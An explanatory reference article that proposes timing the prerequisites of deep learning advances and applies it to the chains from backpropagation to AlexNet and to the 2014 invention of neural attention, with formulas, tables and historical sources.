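# Dependency chains behind major deep learning advances

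## How to time a dependency chain

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains large neural networks on data. Its best-known advances include neural attention (2014), which lets a network pick out the relevant parts of its input, the transformer (2017), the network design behind most current language models, and the chatbot ChatGPT (2022). Here, an advance is a published result or released system that later work built on, and a dependency chain is a series of advances in which each needed the one before it. For each advance in a chain, the question is why it did not appear earlier. It may have needed a faster chip or a dataset, or only somebody to think of it and try it.

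How much of past progress consisted of thinking matters to anyone who forecasts what AI-run research will do, and dates can partly answer that question. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, AI agents at AI companies already write code and carry out experiments, though people still set the priorities. If such systems come to do research many times faster than people, the thinking will take less time, but a training run will still take as long as the hardware needs. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in *From AGI to ASI* that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed would have to run ever larger experiments and wait for the results. They expect this to be less of a constraint where the experiments are purely digital. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accounts for the delays caused by physical experiments and still judges a century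 of technological progress in a decade more likely than not.

### Some machine-learning vocabulary

A neural network is a program made of interconnected nodes in layers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines its weights as the numbers that represent the strength of the connections between nodes, and training as the repeated adjustment of those weights on examples. The adjustments are guided by the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. For every weight, the training program calculates how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The full list of these amounts is the gradient. The program then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

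Training is therefore mostly arithmetic, and researchers measure the amount of it, called compute, in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A machine's speed is its FLOP per second. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for computer graphics, suit neural networks because they do very many of these operations in parallel. According to MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, the ENIAC computer of 1946 managed about 500 FLOP per second, and a current H100 GPU peaks at about 990 trillion. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its date, takes around 10^26 FLOP to train. At 40% of peak, the speed assumed in the essay, one H100 would need some 8,000 years for that, so developers run many thousands of them at once.

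A token is a word or a piece of a word. A language model takes a sequence of tokens and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Its loss is the average, over a text, of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. If the model always gave that token a probability of 1/2, its loss would be 1 bit. If it always gave it 1/8, its loss would be 3 bits. According to MIT FutureTech, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1948 that statistics could predict the next token of English text, and in the same paper he proposed entropy as the measure for such predictions.

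A recurrent network is a neural network that reads a sequence one token at a time, passing a summary of what it has read to the next step. In 1990, Jeffrey Elman proposed using one to predict the next token. Each step needs the result of the previous step, so a GPU cannot process all the tokens of a sentence at once.

### What counts as a prerequisite

A prerequisite is an earlier result, machine, dataset or tool without which nobody could have made the advance or shown that it worked. Software tools are easier to overlook than earlier results, hardware and data. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) lists five factors to explain why deep learning boomed only decades after researchers knew its methods. Two of them are tools: programming languages such as Python and Julia that beginners can pick up quickly, and software that computes gradients automatically.

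The last kind is a demonstration that justifies the expense. Before anyone spends millions on a training run, somebody has to show that a small version works. In *gpt 2*, the blogger dynomight tells the story of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in these terms. Compute got cheaper, so researchers could run more experiments with compute-hungry models. The promising results drew in people and money, which paid for more experiments. In such a loop, the missing piece can be evidence, even when the chips and the method are available.

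A library, chip or dataset described in a paper is a dependency only if a competent group at the time could not have got the same result without it. Otherwise it was a convenience, however prominent it is in the paper. In an essay, MIT FutureTech draws a related distinction between necessary inputs and the binding one. It argues that ideas, data, efficient hardware and money were all necessary to reach modern AI, but that hardware efficiency set the pace for most of seventy years.

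Hardware is harder to date than a paper because it gets cheaper over time instead of arriving on a particular day. By the essay's rough estimate, training a model of Claude Opus's size on the leading supercomputer technology of 2012 would have cost about $12 billion in today's money, compared with about $105 million in 2026. A government could conceivably have paid $12 billion, but a university group could not, so on hardware alone the two would have been ready in different years. A date for a hardware prerequisite therefore means little without a budget.

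### The ready date and the three times

Once the list of prerequisites exists, the rest is subtraction. The ready date of an advance is the day on which its last prerequisite became available:

ready date = latest date among the prerequisites

The interval between two neighbouring advances in a chain has three parts. Waiting time runs from the previous advance to the ready date, when everything the new advance needed was available. Unused time runs from the ready date to the start of the project that produced the new advance. Working time runs from the start of the project to publication. If the project began before the ready date, unused time is zero and working time runs from the ready date.

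The three times always add up to the whole interval. Waiting time cannot be negative, because the previous advance is one of the prerequisites and so the ready date cannot fall before it. This three-part division is specific to this reference and is not an established method in the history of science. Someone with a different purpose might well divide the interval at other points.

Working time is the most mixed of the three, because it includes thinking, coding, data labelling and experiments. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, is a small example. It gives an AI system one H100, a budget of 40 GPU hours and 120 hours of wall-clock time. One of the system's tools only pauses it until an experiment finishes. If the system uses its whole compute budget, the GPU runs for 40 hours, a third of the time allowed, and thinking faster doesn't shorten that.

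Here is an invented case. In January 2010 a group publishes method A. In January 2016 another group publishes method B, a translation system that builds on A, having started work in March 2015. A historian lists four prerequisites for B:

- method A itself (January 2010)
- a public collection of translated sentences (March 2012)
- a software library that computes gradients automatically (February 2013)
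- a GPU with enough memory to hold the network (September 2014)

The ready date is September 2014, the last of these dates. Of the 72 months between A and B, 56 were waiting time, 6 were unused and 10 were working time.

| Prerequisites on the list | Ready date | Waiting (months) | Unused (months) | Working (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | September 2014 | 56 | 6 | 10 |
| Without the software library | September 2014 | 56 | 6 | 10 |
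| Without the GPU | February 2013 | 37 | 25 | 10 |
| Without the GPU and the library | March 2012 | 26 | 36 | 10 |

Removing the library from the list changes nothing, because it was not the last dependency to arrive. Removing the GPU, on the ground that the group could have split its network across two older chips, quadruples the unused time. On the full list, B is compute-limited, meaning that the hardware set its date, and researchers who needed no time to think or work could have brought it forward by at most 16 months. On the shortest list, that maximum rises to 46 months, and B looks largely idea-limited, because nobody started for three years after it became possible. Most of the difference comes from one disputed judgement about memory chips.

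If the group had begun in March 2014, six months before the GPU went on sale, the rule for early starters would give zero unused time and 16 months of working time. The project's first six months would count as waiting time, although people would presumably have been thinking hard throughout. Waiting time is therefore an upper limit on how long an advance was idle because its prerequisites were missing.

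### The link to project planning

The "latest date" rule comes from engineering. In the late 1950s James Kelley, of the computer maker Remington Rand UNIVAC, and Morgan Walker, of the chemicals company DuPont, worked out how to schedule large projects by computer. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, draw each job as an arrow between two numbered events, where an event is a moment at which some jobs have finished and others can begin. If job (i, j) takes time y(i, j), the earliest time of event j is

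t(j) = max over all jobs (i, j) leading into j of [ t(i) + y(i, j) ]

starting from t(0) = 0. In words: nothing can start until the slowest chain of jobs leading to it has finished. A ready date is t(j) for the event "work on this advance can begin". Kelley and Walker also treat the delivery of materials and the authorisation of funds as jobs with durations of their own, which is just how a chip launch or a persuasive demonstration enters a dependency chain.

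A job is critical if any delay to it delays the whole project. The other jobs have float, the amount they can slip without delaying the project. In the invented case, the GPU is critical, the library has 19 months of float and the translated sentences have 30. If the GPU had come out three years sooner, the ready date would have moved by only 19 months, because at that point the library becomes critical. Faster thinking is limited in the same way, since speeding up one job helps only until another becomes critical. Every job, including a large experiment, also has what Kelley and Walker call a "crash duration", the shortest time it can take however much is spent on it.

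The analogy with project planning fails in two places. A planner's formula assumes that each job starts as soon as it can, so it leaves out idle time, but research has no manager who notices that everything is ready and assigns somebody to begin. Planners also know roughly how long it takes to pour a foundation, while the length of a research project is harder to predict. For applied research, Kelley and Walker treated the duration of each job as a random variable, and then met difficulties, "partly philosophical and partly mathematical", even in saying how critical a job is. A historian has an easier task here because the durations are past and fixed, but has to work out the list of jobs, which nobody wrote down in advance.

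### Where the dates mislead

Papers come out after the inventions they describe, so dating an advance by its paper places it too late. The critical path method is itself an example. Kelley and Walker, in *The origins of CPM*, date its development from December 1956 to February 1959. Mosaic Project Services' *A Brief History of Scheduling* records trials on plant shutdowns in 1957 and a first paper in March 1959, more than a year after DuPont had tried the method on real plants. AI companies leave a similar gap today. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, saw test scores for three internal Anthropic models that were better than any the public had seen.

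The effect of publication delay on the three times depends on who did the next piece of work. Publication is the right date for a prerequisite if outsiders built on it, because they could not do so before reading it, but insiders had the result earlier. If one laboratory produced the whole chain and published everything six months late, waiting time would still be correct, because both of its endpoints would shift by six months. Unused time would be six months too short and working time six months too long, because the project's start date would not shift.

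The date work began is the hardest to find. Papers usually have a publication date but seldom mention when the work started, so historians rely on interviews and recollections, which people tend to shape to fit the outcome. For example, four laboratories claimed to have discovered the opiate receptor, and each could give a plausible account of its own research to support the claim. Where there is no good evidence of a start date, it is more honest to give a single figure that combines unused time and working time.

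Hindsight also shapes the list of prerequisites. In the 1960s, two American studies traced recent technologies back to the research behind them. Project Hindsight, which looked at weapon systems, went back about twenty years and found that basic science had contributed little. TRACES set no such limit and found a large contribution. The studies disagreed partly because they stopped at different points, and anyone tracing a dependency chain must also choose where to stop, since every prerequisite has prerequisites. A subtler problem is that knowing the answer makes the winning combination look obvious. A historian who sees in 2026 that three published ideas fit together will readily put the ready date at the day the third one appeared, but researchers at the time had hundreds of published ideas to choose from and nothing to show them which three mattered.

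Failed attempts are the worst gap, because most leave no record. Some of the time that looks unused may have been full of people who tried and failed. If they failed because the networks of the day were too small, the list lacks a hardware prerequisite and the ready date should be later. If they failed because of a mistake that a better researcher would have caught, the ready date stands and somebody else could have made the advance sooner. The published record is usually not enough to tell these cases apart. The best evidence comes from later researchers running the method on the old hardware and data, and for most advances nobody has done that.

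## From backpropagation to AlexNet, 1986 to 2012

In October 2012 three researchers from the University of Toronto presented AlexNet, a neural network that had just won a photograph-recognition contest by a wide margin. Over the next year or two, computer vision researchers largely switched to neural networks. AlexNet's training algorithm dated from 1986 and its basic design from 1989. The long gap before AlexNet makes this chain a good first trial of the ready-date method, because new results, hardware and data all arrived in that time, mostly on known dates.

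### Backpropagation

The slow way to get the gradient is to nudge each weight in turn and rerun the network, which for a million weights means a million runs. Backpropagation gets the whole gradient from one run forwards and one calculation backwards. Take a network with a single neuron in each layer. Neuron k multiplies the previous neuron's output by a weight, z_k = w_k · a_{k−1}, and passes the result through a fixed curve f, the activation function, so that a_k = f(z_k). Write δ_k for the change in the loss L per small change in z_k. The chain rule of calculus then gives

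δ_k = f′(z_k) · w_{k+1} · δ_{k+1}

∂L/∂w_k = δ_k · a_{k−1}

The program calculates δ for the last layer first, where it can compare the output with the right answer, and then moves back one layer at a time. In full-sized layers, it sums over many connections, but the steps are the same.

At each layer, backpropagation multiplies the error signal δ by the activation function's slope and a weight. If that product is typically 0.1, the gradient five layers back is 100,000 times smaller, and the early layers hardly learn. Most researchers avoided deep networks for years because of this weakness.

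Several people invented backpropagation independently. In *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a 2012 lecture, Geoffrey Hinton credits Paul Werbos with probably the first proper version, in a 1974 thesis. Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams reinvented it in 1981 but dropped it because it did badly on the first problem they tried. In 1985 Hinton tried again and found that it worked pretty well. He mentions no new machine or tool behind the second attempt, so a lack of ideas seems to have limited progress during those four years.

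David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation with a 1986 paper in *Nature*. Hinton acknowledged in a later interview that the calculus was not new. He recalled that a likely referee was impressed that a network trained on simple facts about family trees had formed interpretable representations of words.

### The 1989 digit reader

In an ordinary layer, every neuron has its own weight for every pixel. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image, so the network needs far fewer weights. This works because an edge looks the same wherever it appears. Pooling layers condense neighbouring outputs into one number, such as their maximum.

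Yann LeCun, who had worked with Hinton in Toronto, trained such networks with backpropagation to read postcodes. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) used digits from the US Postal Service and reached a 1% error rate while rejecting about 9% of them as too uncertain. They trained the network on 7,291 handwritten digits and 2,549 printed ones.

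In *Deep Neural Nets*, Karpathy describes rebuilding a 1989 LeCun network and retraining it with modern methods. He points out that the original paper has the same parts as a current one: a dataset, an architecture, a loss function, an optimiser, and error rates on training and test data. The network had only about 1,000 neurons. By the mid-1990s banks were processing cheques with LeCun's technology. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* identifies few architectural differences between his networks of that decade and AlexNet. They differed much more in size, with 60,000 weights in a 1998 LeCun network and 60 million in AlexNet.

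Between backpropagation and AlexNet, most machine-learning researchers gave up on neural networks. Many preferred support vector machines, which learn only one layer of weights but had better theory and gave repeatable results.

### Graphics cards

Until 2007, anyone who wanted to run a neural network on a GPU had to rewrite the calculation as graphics operations. Two groups did this in 2005 and got modest speed-ups. In 2007 Nvidia released the first version of CUDA, which let programmers write for its GPUs in a language similar to C. Demand was weak at first. According to Understanding AI, downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years.

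The first large demonstration of training a neural network on graphics processors came in June 2009, in *Large-Scale Deep Unsupervised Learning Using Graphics Processors*. Raina, Madhavan and Ng trained a network with 100 million weights in about a day instead of several weeks. They reported a speed-up of up to 55 times over a dual-core processor, or 70 in another version of the paper. Their network learned from unlabelled data, one layer at a time, and did not share weights between positions. AlexNet used its 60 million weights to make 630 million connections by sharing them, so each training example took far more arithmetic than it would in a network with as many weights but no sharing.

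In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) ran something close to a controlled test of the hardware. They trained a plain network without convolutions using ordinary backpropagation, and changed little except the network's size and the machine. The task was MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of digits and 10,000 test images. Their best network had 12 million weights and five hidden layers (the layers between input and output). After 114.5 hours of training, it misread 35 of the test digits, an error rate of 0.35% against a previous best of 0.39%. Their graphics card ran backpropagation 40 times faster than the computer's main processor, which would have needed about 190 days for the same run. They also used compute to make up for limited data, by continually stretching and rotating the training digits so that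 the network rarely saw the same image twice.

In January 2011 the same laboratory moved to convolutional networks on GPUs. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported the best published results on MNIST and on two small sets of object images, NORB and CIFAR-10. The laboratory's network, DanNet, went on to win four image-recognition contests that year, according to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a history published by the Computer History Museum.

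University groups needed GPUs to train large networks, but a company with Google's budget could do without them. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) trained a network with a billion connections on 1,000 ordinary machines for three days.

### ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li, who joined Princeton in January 2007, had already built Caltech 101, a collection of 9,000 images in 101 categories. She had noticed that vision algorithms did better with larger and more varied training sets. She next planned to cover every kind of object people commonly encounter, a number one vision scientist had estimated at about 30,000. She started from WordNet, a database of 140,000 words, and removed verbs, adjectives and intangible nouns, which left about 22,000 categories.

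Li planned to collect candidate images through Google's image search and have students check them. She and her student Jia Deng worked out that this would take more than 18 years. Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay, cut the time to two years. Three people looked at each of the 14 million images.

Few colleagues thought the algorithms of the day would benefit from so many pictures, and a mentor told Li she had taken the idea "way too far". The 2009 computer vision conference accepted the ImageNet paper, but only as a poster. To attract interest, Li began an annual contest in 2010 using part of the dataset, with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers collected test images that were not in the published dataset.

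Eleven teams entered the ImageNet competition in 2010, and fewer entered in 2011. Support vector machines won both times, and the 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 winner. Li began to wonder whether the critics were right. Nobody had yet entered a deep neural network, although the images were public and researchers had demonstrated GPU training in 2009.

### AlexNet

In 2011 Ilya Sutskever persuaded Alex Krizhevsky, another of Hinton's students, to train a convolutional network on ImageNet. Krizhevsky had already written CUDA code for such networks and used it on CIFAR-10. According to Hsu, he extended the code to run on more than one GPU, trained the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house, and spent about a year adjusting its settings and retraining it.

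In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe a network of 650,000 neurons with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. A single GTX 580 card had too little memory for the network, so they split it across two. Training took five to six days, or about 90 passes through the 1.2 million images. At that speed, one computer with two such cards could have finished at most 60 to 70 full runs in a year, and quicker thinking by the researchers would have shortened only the time between runs.

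The contest measured top-5 error, the share of test images for which the right label was missing from a system's five best guesses. AlexNet's error was 15.3%, and the runner-up's was 26.2%. AlexNet's entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on all of ImageNet. One network alone scored 18.2%. On the 2010 contest data, a version with half as many filters, trained on one GPU, had an error 1.2 points higher. One network trained on a single GTX 580 would therefore probably still have won by about seven points, though it did need a fast GPU.

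One of three smaller ideas that helped was the rectified linear unit (ReLU), f(x) = max(0, x), which Krizhevsky and his co-authors took from a 2010 paper by Vinod Nair and Hinton. The usual activation function, tanh, flattens out at both ends, where its slope is close to zero and the gradient shrinks, while ReLU has a slope of 1 for every positive input. On CIFAR-10, a small network with ReLUs reached 25% training error six times faster than one with tanh. If the same factor held for AlexNet, each run would have taken about a month with tanh, and the three researchers write that they could not have experimented with such large networks using it.

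AlexNet also used dropout, which the Toronto group published in 2012. For each training example, the program switches off half the neurons in a layer at random, so none can depend on particular others. This reduces overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. Without dropout, AlexNet overfitted substantially, even with 1.2 million labelled images.

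The remaining idea was better starting weights. In *A brief history of deep learning*, Gao dates it to 2006, when Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh showed that backpropagation works in deep networks if the initial weights are well chosen. They found those weights by first training each layer on unlabelled data. AlexNet did not need this stage and started with small random weights.

### Hinton's list

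In the lecture slides *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets* (2015), Hinton gave four reasons why backpropagation had disappointed in the 1980s: labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, researchers initialized the weights in a "stupid" way, and they used the wrong activation function.

The dates and sizes of the datasets mostly support Hinton's claim about data. AlexNet's 1.2 million training images are about 165 times LeCun's 7,291 handwritten digits, and the full ImageNet of 15 million is about 2,000 times. Since the full set only reduced the error from 16.4% to 15.3%, "hundreds", the word Hinton used in his 2012 lecture, is closer to what the win required than "thousands". In that lecture he also said that computers had been thousands of times too slow, but he later said millions. Cireşan and colleagues estimate that computing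 power per euro grew 100 to 1,000 times a decade, which over 26 years comes to between 160,000 and 60 million times. "Millions" falls within that range, but neither of Hinton's figures is a measurement.

The other two faults explain less of the delay. The 2010 digit network used tanh and small random starting weights, and it still set a record once a GPU made training fast enough. The case for ReLU is stronger for photographs. Hinton's view had also changed. In the abstract of an earlier talk, he argued that vision systems would have to learn useful feature detectors from unlabelled images, but his team then won the 2012 ImageNet competition with a network trained almost entirely on labelled ones. Researchers therefore spent some of the years after 2006 on unsupervised pre-training, which large labelled datasets made unnecessary, and gave less attention to plain supervised training.

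### The ready date and the three times

The calculation below covers the 274 months from LeCun's 1989 papers, dated to December, to the presentation of AlexNet in October 2012. It uses June when the sources give only a year. They give only 2011 for the project's start, so unused and working time could each be off by about six months.

| Prerequisites besides the 1989 network | Ready date | Waiting (months) | Unused (months) | Working (months) |
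|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA and ImageNet | June 2009 | 234 | 24 | 16 |
| CUDA only | June 2007 | 210 | 48 | 16 |
| CUDA, ImageNet and ReLU | June 2010 | 246 | 12 | 16 |
| CUDA, ImageNet, ReLU and dropout | July 2012 | 271 | 0 | 3 |

If ImageNet counts as a prerequisite, AlexNet was limited by data and the unused time is two years. Otherwise it was limited by compute and the unused time is four years. The argument for leaving ImageNet out is that GPU-trained networks had won on smaller datasets, which shows that the method already worked. If the advance is the January 2011 paper by Cireşan's group instead of AlexNet, it came 43 months after CUDA's release in June 2007. Nobody has recorded when that work started, so the 43 months include both unused and working time. June 2007 may also be too early a date for the hardware. If the cards of 2007 were too slow, the hardware became ready sometime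 between then and June 2009, when Raina and colleagues had a large network running on GPUs. ImageNet came out that same month.

ImageNet counts as a prerequisite because prerequisites include whatever was needed to show that an advance worked. The 2011 contest wins did not persuade vision researchers. Around 2012, their leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so, in the reviewers' view, gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The prologue to the 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper describes that decision, and the epilogue calls Li's ImageNet dataset "the essential missing ingredient".

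The last two rows of the table show a problem with the method. Dropout needed no new chip or dataset, only the idea, which came largely from the AlexNet team. Listing it as a prerequisite therefore counts a year of their own work as waiting. ReLU is harder to classify because it came from an earlier paper and may have saved weeks per run, but it is one line of arithmetic that anyone could have tried. This makes the first row the most defensible. In that row, 40 of the 274 months, about 15%, fall after the ready date, and faster researchers could have shortened that period.

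Faster researchers could also have made AlexNet's dependencies ready earlier. AlexNet came three years after ImageNet and 26 years after the *Nature* paper, and other AI advances have also, on average, followed their datasets sooner than their algorithms. ImageNet itself depended on Mechanical Turk, which had launched only a couple of years before Li needed it, and the labelling took two years. If someone with her plan had started when the site opened, the dataset could have existed by about 2007, the year CUDA came out. Up to two years of AlexNet's wait could therefore have been avoided by starting ImageNet earlier.

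## The invention of neural attention in 2014

AlexNet took images of a fixed size and chose among 1,000 labels, but in translation the input and output both vary in length, and their lengths usually differ. According to Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio's *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), neural networks had mostly played a minor part in machine translation, scoring or re-ranking the output of conventional statistical systems. Attention came out of attempts to translate with a single neural network.

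### The encoder-decoder

An encoder-decoder divides the work between two networks. The encoder reads the source sentence and condenses it into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The decoder writes the translation from that vector, one word at a time. In the recurrent version,

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

c = h_T

s_i = g(s_{i−1}, y_{i−1}, c)

Here x_t is the source word at position t, h_t is the encoder's summary of the words up to and including that one, and T is the number of source words. The final summary becomes c, the only information the decoder receives about the source sentence. The decoder's state s_i depends on its previous state, the word y_{i−1} it has just produced, and c.

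In slides about their work, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2015) trace the encoder-decoder to a 1997 paper by Ramón Ñeco and Mikel Forcada. Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom revived the idea in October 2013 with a convolutional encoder, but used it only to re-rank candidates from a conventional translation system. In June 2014, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues made both the encoder and the decoder recurrent in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*. They trained the network on pairs of phrases for about three days and used its scores to improve a conventional system.

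Ordinary tanh units gave them no meaningful results. They needed a gated unit, which keeps a fraction z of each number in the old summary and replaces the rest:

h_t = z · h_{t−1} + (1 − z) · (new candidate value)

The network recalculates z at every word. Where z is close to 1, the error signal passes back almost undiminished, so the gradient does not vanish over a long sentence. The LSTM (long short-term memory) unit, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, has more gates and also keeps the gradient from vanishing.

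In September 2014, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le at Google used two four-layer LSTMs to translate whole sentences directly (*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*). Their network had 384 million weights. One GPU processed about 1,700 words per second, which was too slow, so they spread the network over eight GPUs and reached 6,300. Training still took about ten days.

### One vector for every sentence

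The vector c is the same size whether the sentence has five words or fifty. Yoshua Bengio, who led the Montréal laboratory where Cho and Bahdanau worked, told Turing Post that translating this way was like reading a whole book in French and then writing the English version from memory.

The usual measure of the damage is BLEU, which compares a machine's translation with a human one. For each n from 1 to 4, a program calculates p_n, the share of the machine's n-word runs that also occur in the human version. Then

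BLEU = 100 · B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

where B is 1 unless the machine's output is too short, in which case it is lower. A good translation that uses different words can score badly, so small differences mean little.

*On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) compared a recurrent encoder-decoder, trained for about 110 hours, with Moses, a standard statistical system, on English-to-French news. Over all test sentences, the network scored 13.92 and Moses 33.30. On sentences of 10 to 20 words, the scores were 20.99 and 32.00, so the gap shrank from 19 points to 11. Besides sentence length, the network's limited vocabulary hurt its score. It covered only the 30,000 most common words in each language, and on sentences of all lengths without unknown words, the network scored 23.45.

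Bahdanau and his co-authors then trained networks with and without attention on the same data, for about the same number of hours. They ran the comparison twice, once with training sentences of up to 30 words and once with up to 50.

| System | BLEU, all sentences | BLEU, no unknown words |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder, up to 30 words | 13.93 | 24.19 |
| With attention, up to 30 words | 21.50 | 31.44 |
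| Encoder-decoder, up to 50 words | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| With attention, up to 50 words | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| With attention, up to 50 words, trained longer | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses | 33.30 | 35.63 |

The network with attention translated better than the one without it, even when it was trained only on shorter sentences. When it was trained on sentences of up to 50 words, its translation quality no longer fell as test sentences got longer. Moses, a phrase-based translation system, still scored higher across all test sentences, mainly because it could handle rare words.

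One test sentence defines an admitting privilege as a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The plain network's translation began well, but after about 30 words it made the right depend on "son état de santé", his state of health. The network with attention translated the whole sentence correctly.

Google's results complicate the diagnosis. Sutskever and colleagues also compressed every sentence into a fixed vector, but their model had no trouble with long sentences. Their vector had 8,000 numbers, compared with 1,000 in Montréal, and they reversed the source sentence, which brought its first words close to the first words of the translation. Reversal alone raised BLEU from 25.9 to 30.6. That is higher than the 28.45 of the best network with attention, though the comparison is unfair because Google used a larger vocabulary of 80,000 French words.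 In *Introduction to Neural Machine Translation with GPUs (part 3)*, Cho concluded in 2015 that a fixed vector can handle long sentences if the network is large, which takes more compute and memory. The severity of the bottleneck therefore depended on the size of the network, and attention avoided it with less compute and memory.

### The attention calculation

With attention, the encoder keeps a separate vector h_j, an annotation, for each source word. One recurrent network reads the sentence forwards and another reads it backwards, and the annotation joins their two states at word j, so it describes that word in its context. Before writing word i of the translation, the decoder gives every source word a score:

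e_ij = v · tanh(W s_{i−1} + U h_j)

The weights v, W and U form a small network of their own, and the score is a single number for how relevant source word j is to the next word of the translation. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

The decoder then takes the weighted average of the annotations,

c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

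and uses c_i where it used to have the fixed c.

Suppose the source is "the black cat" and the decoder has written "le". To keep the arithmetic short, let each annotation have two numbers instead of 2,000: (1, 0) for "the", (0, 1) for "black" and (2, 2) for "cat". Let the scores be 0, 1 and 3. Their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 20.09, which add up to 23.80, so the weights are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. The average is

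c = 0.04 · (1, 0) + 0.11 · (0, 1) + 0.84 · (2, 2) ≈ (1.73, 1.80)

This is close to the annotation for "cat", and the decoder writes "chat". At the next step the scores might be 0, 3 and 1. Most of the weight moves back to "black", c becomes about (0.27, 1.07), and the decoder writes "noir". The weights move backwards through the source because French puts the adjective after the noun.

Every step of the calculation has a gradient, so backpropagation can train v, W and U together with the rest of the network, using only the finished translations and no labels showing which words correspond. Choosing a single source word would have been a discrete step with no usable gradient, so Bengio's group spread the weight over all of them.

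Attention requires one score for every pair of source and target words, or 900 scores for a 30-word sentence with a 30-word translation. In the Montréal tests on sentences of up to 50 words, the plain network made 600,000 weight updates in 108 hours, and the one with attention made 288,000 in 111 hours on the same model of GPU. Each update took about twice as long with attention, but the network that used it still translated better after about half as many updates.

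### Bahdanau's account

Dzmitry Bahdanau was an intern from Jacobs University in Germany. About ten years later he described the invention in a letter to Andrej Karpathy, and Turing Post reproduced part of the letter. He had doubted from the start that a vector could hold a sequence of words, but he wanted a PhD place, so he wrote code and fixed bugs on Cho's translation project. After Bengio offered him the place, Bahdanau began looking for a way around the bottleneck.

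Dzmitry Bahdanau's first design had two cursors, one moving through the source sentence and one through the translation, much like an earlier model by Alex Graves. It seemed unsuited to translation and too hard to build in the five weeks left of his internship, so he tried moving both cursors forward in step. That partly worked, but he found it inelegant. He then decided to let the decoder learn where to look in the source, an idea inspired by school translation exercises in which his eyes had moved back and forth between the two texts. He implemented this as a softmax followed by a weighted average of the encoder's states, and said it "worked great from the very first try".

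The group hurried to publish because they knew Google was somewhat ahead with its eight-GPU model, while theirs ran on a single GPU. Bahdanau called the network RNNSearch, and Bengio added the word "attention" during the final revisions. Bahdanau admits that he did not foresee attention becoming the core operation of a network, as it did in the transformer.

The recollection is ten years old, so it may not be exact, but the training records are consistent with it. Each of the paper's attention networks trained on a single GPU for between 111 and 252 hours. The longest run took a week and a half, so five weeks allowed only a few such runs in sequence on one machine.

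### Rival claims

Graves had published a kind of attention in August 2013, in a network that turned typed text into handwriting. Sutskever and colleagues credit him with introducing differentiable attention. His network placed a soft window over the characters it was drawing. The window could only move forwards, which suits handwriting, but translation often requires going back to earlier source words. Bahdanau and colleagues removed this restriction by scoring every source word again at each step.

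Two similar systems followed within weeks. Graves and his colleagues at DeepMind published the Neural Turing Machine in October 2014. Fleuret's lecture slides, *Attention for Memory and Sequence Translation*, describe it as a controller network that reads from and writes to a memory matrix through several "heads". The Neural Turing Machine paper cites Bahdanau's, which came out seven weeks earlier, but that was probably too little time to build the whole system in response. Facebook published Memory Networks the same month. Cho regards both as variants of the translation model, with the annotations as the memory, the attention mechanism as the read head and the decoder as the controller. Memory Networks fit this description less closely at first, because the 2014 version picked out single memories and needed labels showing which were relevant. A 2015 version used a weighted average instead.

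The oldest claim belongs to Schmidhuber. In the early 1990s he proposed a slow network that writes the weights of a second, fast network while reading a sequence. For each input j, the slow network produces two vectors, now called a key k_j and a value v_j, and adds their outer product (the grid of all products of their entries) to the fast weights:

M = Σ_j v_j k_jᵀ

When the fast network receives an input q, its output is

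M q = Σ_j (k_j · q) v_j

This is a sum of the values, each weighted by how well its key matches q. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) proves that it is formally equivalent to linearised self-attention, which omits the usual softmax.

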